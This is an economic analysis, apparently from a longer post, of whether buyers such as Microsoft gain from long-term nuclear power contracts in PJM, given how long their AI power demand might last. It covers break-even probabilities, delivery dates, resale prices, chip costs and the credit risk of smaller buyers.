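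Whether $58 is plausible depends on what the buyer would do without the contract. If its data center would otherwise stand idle, the power is worth far more than that. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, values a gigawatt of AI computing at $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Collins 2026) finds that customers pay that much only on deals lasting three to six months, and between a quarter and just under half as much on contracts of five years or more. Even at a quarter of Huang's figure, 835 MW would bring in about $8.4 billion a year. The $1.5 billion loss equals 67 days of that revenue, so a contract that got a data center running ten weeks earlier could roughly cover the loss on 15 years of unwanted power.

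But Microsoft's sites in PJM can buy electricity from the grid whether or not the reactor restarts. For a company that can buy and sell at the market price, a MWh is worth that price whether or not it needs the power. The extra benefit has to come from a source such as the right to call the power carbon-free, goodwill from politicians, or a grid with enough generation to supply more data centers. It could also come from the market price rising above $100 when AI companies need the most power.

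All of that together might not be worth $58 per MWh. If it were worth only $20, a buyer that expected to stop needing the power after five years should refuse the contract.

### A need that ends before delivery

The buyer is worse off if its need ends before the reactor starts, because it then has no good years to set against the bad ones. Let S be the yearly benefit if the need lasts for the whole contract, L the yearly loss on resale if the need ends before delivery, and p the chance that it does. Signing pays if

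(1 − p) × S > p × L

which is true as long as p is below S / (S + L).

With S at $500 million and L at $263 million, the limit is 500 / 763, or about 66 percent. A buyer could be right to sign even if it thought there was a 65 percent chance that it would never use the power.

A benefit of $500 million a year works out to $76 per MWh, which again is hard to justify unless the contract gets a data center running sooner. With a benefit of $20 per MWh, or $132 million a year, the limit falls to 33 percent. So the less a buyer gains from a contract, the more we can infer from its decision to sign about how likely it thinks it is to need the power.

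The formula leaves out the option of waiting. A buyer that expected the same offer in two years would do better to wait and see how AI developed. But a reactor's output is limited, and a buyer that waited might lose it to a competitor.

The formula does not include the contract's length, because benefits and losses both run for the full term. A 10-year contract and a 25-year contract therefore have the same limit. The delivery date does matter, because the longer the wait, the more likely it is that the need ends before delivery.

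When the buyer's need for power ends partway through the contract, the contract's length has some effect, but the delivery date has much more. The table is for a buyer that is certain its need will end five years from today and expects to resell the power at $60 afterward. It lists the benefit per MWh the buyer would require while it was still using the power.

| Delivery starts | Years of use | 15-year contract | 20-year contract | 25-year contract |
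|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | $46 | $58 | $67 |
| In 2 years | 3 | $93 | $112 | $126 |
| In 4 years | 1 | $330 | $384 | $421 |
| In 5 years or later | 0 | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

Adding five years to a 20-year contract that starts today raises the required benefit by $9. Delaying delivery by two years raises it by $54, and with a five-year delay no benefit is large enough. A delivery date of 2033 is therefore much stronger evidence of a company's expectations than its choice of a 25-year contract over a 15-year one.

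If Three Mile Island restarts in the second half of 2027, a buyer sure it wouldn't need the power after 2029 would get 2 to 2.5 years of use and would need a benefit of well over $112 per MWh. The same buyer would get little or nothing from Google's uprates, some of which won't be finished until 2032.

This reasoning applies only to power the buyer is bound to pay for, which rules out most of the agreements for unbuilt reactors.

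### What the power would sell for

A resale price of $60 may be too low. Traders buy and sell PJM power through forward contracts, which fix a price now for delivery in later years. On September 8, 2026, power at PJM's West Hub traded at $83.90 per MWh for 2027, $85.35 for 2028 and $81.50 for 2029, according to ENGIE Resources' *PJM Market update* (2026).

Those prices are for on-peak hours, the weekday hours when electricity is most expensive. A reactor also runs at night and on weekends, which together make up a little over half the year. Assuming power in those hours sold for $55 per MWh, the reactor's output would be worth about $68 per MWh on average.

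The reactor would also earn payments for being available, which the latest auction set at $333.44 per MW per day for 2027–28, according to PJM. This comes to $92 million a year, or $14 per MWh, on the 760 MW of grid rights transferred from Eddystone. If the contract passed these payments on to the buyer, the power would be worth about $82 per MWh.

At least one buyer has already agreed to pay prices like this into the 2030s. In November, Talen Energy's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026) announced the sale of 750 MW of capacity for seven years, ending in 2036, for about $100 million a year. That is about $365 per MW per day, 10% more than the auction price.

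Energy prices have been less steady. In January the forward price for 2027 was $66.40, according to ENGIE's *PJM update* (2026), and it rose 26 percent over the next eight months. The actual price of energy averaged $50.28 in 2025, according to PJM (2025), and November's average rose from $28.30 in 2024 to $47.10 in 2025. ENGIE's forward prices also stop at 2029, while the buyer in the example would be reselling power from about 2033 to 2047.

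The table shows how the example changes with the resale price. The last column uses the $500 million benefit and applies when the buyer's need for the power may end before delivery.

| Resale price per MWh | Yearly result after year 5 | Value at start of delivery | Benefit per MWh needed in years 1–5 | Highest chance of no need at which signing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | −$395 million | −$2.3 billion | $88 | 56% |
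| $50 | −$329 million | −$1.9 billion | $73 | 60% |
| $60 | −$263 million | −$1.5 billion | $58 | 66% |
| $80 | −$132 million | −$0.8 billion | $29 | 79% |
| $140 | +$263 million | +$1.5 billion | None | Any |

The $140 row covers the case where radical change makes electricity scarce, as in the growth scenarios discussed earlier. The buyer then profits by reselling power it can't use. A buyer certain it wouldn't need the power would expect to break even on resale if it saw a 60 percent chance of $140 and a 40 percent chance of $40.

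### Compared with the cost of the chips

In 2025, Patel and Dean's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimated that building power generation accounts for about 7 percent of the cost of building the whole data center.

Epoch AI's newer model covers annual costs instead. It describes a data center with 1 GW of computing equipment that costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including the cost of the buildings and chips spread over their lifetimes. The site needs 1.14 watts for every watt that reaches the equipment, runs at 71 percent of capacity on average and pays $83.40 per MWh. Its power bill is therefore

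1,000 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 ≈ $591 million a year

which is also 7 percent of the total. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026) itemizes the same model, with $594 million a year for energy, $5.02 billion for servers and $1.17 billion for networking.

The two 7 percent figures measure different things, so their match is partly a coincidence, but the construction figure also looks about right. The data center in Epoch AI's model costs nearly $38 billion to build, and 7 percent of that is $2.7 billion. Restarting Three Mile Island costs about $1.9 billion per GW, or 5 percent, and Constellation's uprates for Google seem to cost about $4.8 billion per GW, or 13 percent.

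Power could make up a larger share of the cost with newer chips. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the chairman of Foxconn, a large electronics manufacturer, expects a one-gigawatt site to spend about $1.3 billion a year on power. If the $47 billion is spread over time roughly as Epoch AI does, power is about 11 or 12 percent of the annual cost. But the estimate seems to assume expensive electricity, because $1.3 billion a year comes to $148 per MWh even if the site draws a full gigawatt around the clock.

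The reactor in the example would supply about 93 percent of the power used by the data center in Epoch AI's model, so the two are close enough in size to compare. The $1.5 billion loss on unwanted power is 4 percent of the cost of building that data center. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion per GW from the research firm Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia, which would put the loss at 3 to 4 percent. The servers alone cost about $21 billion in Epoch AI's model, 14 times the loss.

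A wrong guess about how long chips last would cost the company much more than a wrong guess about power. Epoch AI estimates that its data center would cost about $7 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts seven years and about $13 billion a year if it lasts three. The $6 billion difference is more than 20 times the $263 million that the buyer loses each year on resale.

Analysts expect Microsoft to invest $175 billion in 2026, so a $1.5 billion loss would equal about three days of that spending. All 20 years of payments, $13.2 billion, would equal about four weeks. In the worst case, Microsoft would have no use for the power from the first day and no right to resell it. It would then lose the full $6.5 billion, less than 4 percent of the investment expected for 2026.

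These comparisons show that Microsoft could afford the loss if its forecast was wrong, but not whether it was right to sign. A competent finance department would reject a contract it expected to lose $1.5 billion on, however much the company was spending on chips.

### When every buyer sells at once

The resale price depends on why the buyer no longer needs the power. If Microsoft lost its customers to Google, Google would need more electricity and the price would hold up. If demand for AI fell everywhere, the electricity market would lose the buyers that had been pushing the price up.

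In PJM, those customers are mostly data centers. Forecast peak demand for 2027–28 is 5,250 MW higher than the forecast for the year before, and data centers account for nearly 5,100 MW of the increase (PJM, 2025). *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far* (Howland, 2026) reports that wholesale power costs rose 46 percent to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 it covers. According to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026), consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor asked PJM in November to delay its December capacity auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast. They warned that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily.

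A forward price of $84 is a poor guide to what a buyer would get for its power in an AI slump, because the traders who agreed on it presumably expect data centers to keep growing. The lower rows of forward and spot prices from before the latest rise are more relevant, but even those may be too high. McKinsey's *Powering AI* projects that data centers will account for about 75 percent of the growth in US power demand over the next decade. Without that demand, many new plants, including some that will run on the gas turbines now on order, would be competing for customers.

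It is hard to say how far prices would fall. In a forecast by S&P Global (2026), an 8 percent increase in PJM's demand in 2040 raises the capacity price by $104 per MW per day, or about $4 per MWh. The hyperscalers' nuclear contracts in PJM cover about 9 GW, which is 7 percent of the capacity PJM bought in its latest auction. If that much demand disappeared and the capacity price fell by about as much as it rises in the forecast, the buyers would lose a few dollars per MWh. The price of energy would fall too, and a real slump would remove more demand than these contracts cover.

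At a resale price of $40, the loss in the example rises from $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion. If all the hyperscalers' contracts for existing reactors, which cover nearly 11 GW, had the same terms and went wrong in the same way, the buyers would lose about $30 billion in total. That is 4 percent of what analysts expect the five largest hyperscalers to invest in 2026.

McKinsey thinks companies probably aren't building too many data centers and that the power industry is more likely to build too little than too much in the next few years. If so, a buyer that changed its mind in 2029 would have no trouble selling its power. That forecast is less reassuring for a buyer that might have to sell in 2038.

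### Companies that could not absorb the loss

Even a hyperscaler would find losses on power hard to absorb in a slump, because it would also be writing off chips worth many times those losses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so as a group they have less money to spare than they used to.

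A smaller company could fail. Suppose a data center developer has $400 million a year left after paying its lenders. The loss from reselling the reactor's power at $60 would use up two-thirds of that, and at $40 nearly all of it. A take-or-pay contract with no right to resell would cost $658 million a year, which the company couldn't pay. A slump would probably also have reduced the $400 million.

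Bankruptcy also limits how much the buyer can lose. An indebted company might sign a contract that a safer company would refuse, because the indebted company would keep the gains if AI boomed and leave the reactor's owner with most of the losses if it didn't. Reactor owners have good reason to turn such buyers away or to demand guarantees that the buyers can't provide.

Whether a company has a 20-year nuclear contract therefore depends partly on whether reactor owners trust its credit. OpenAI's lack of one is weak evidence that it expects to need power for less time than Microsoft does.
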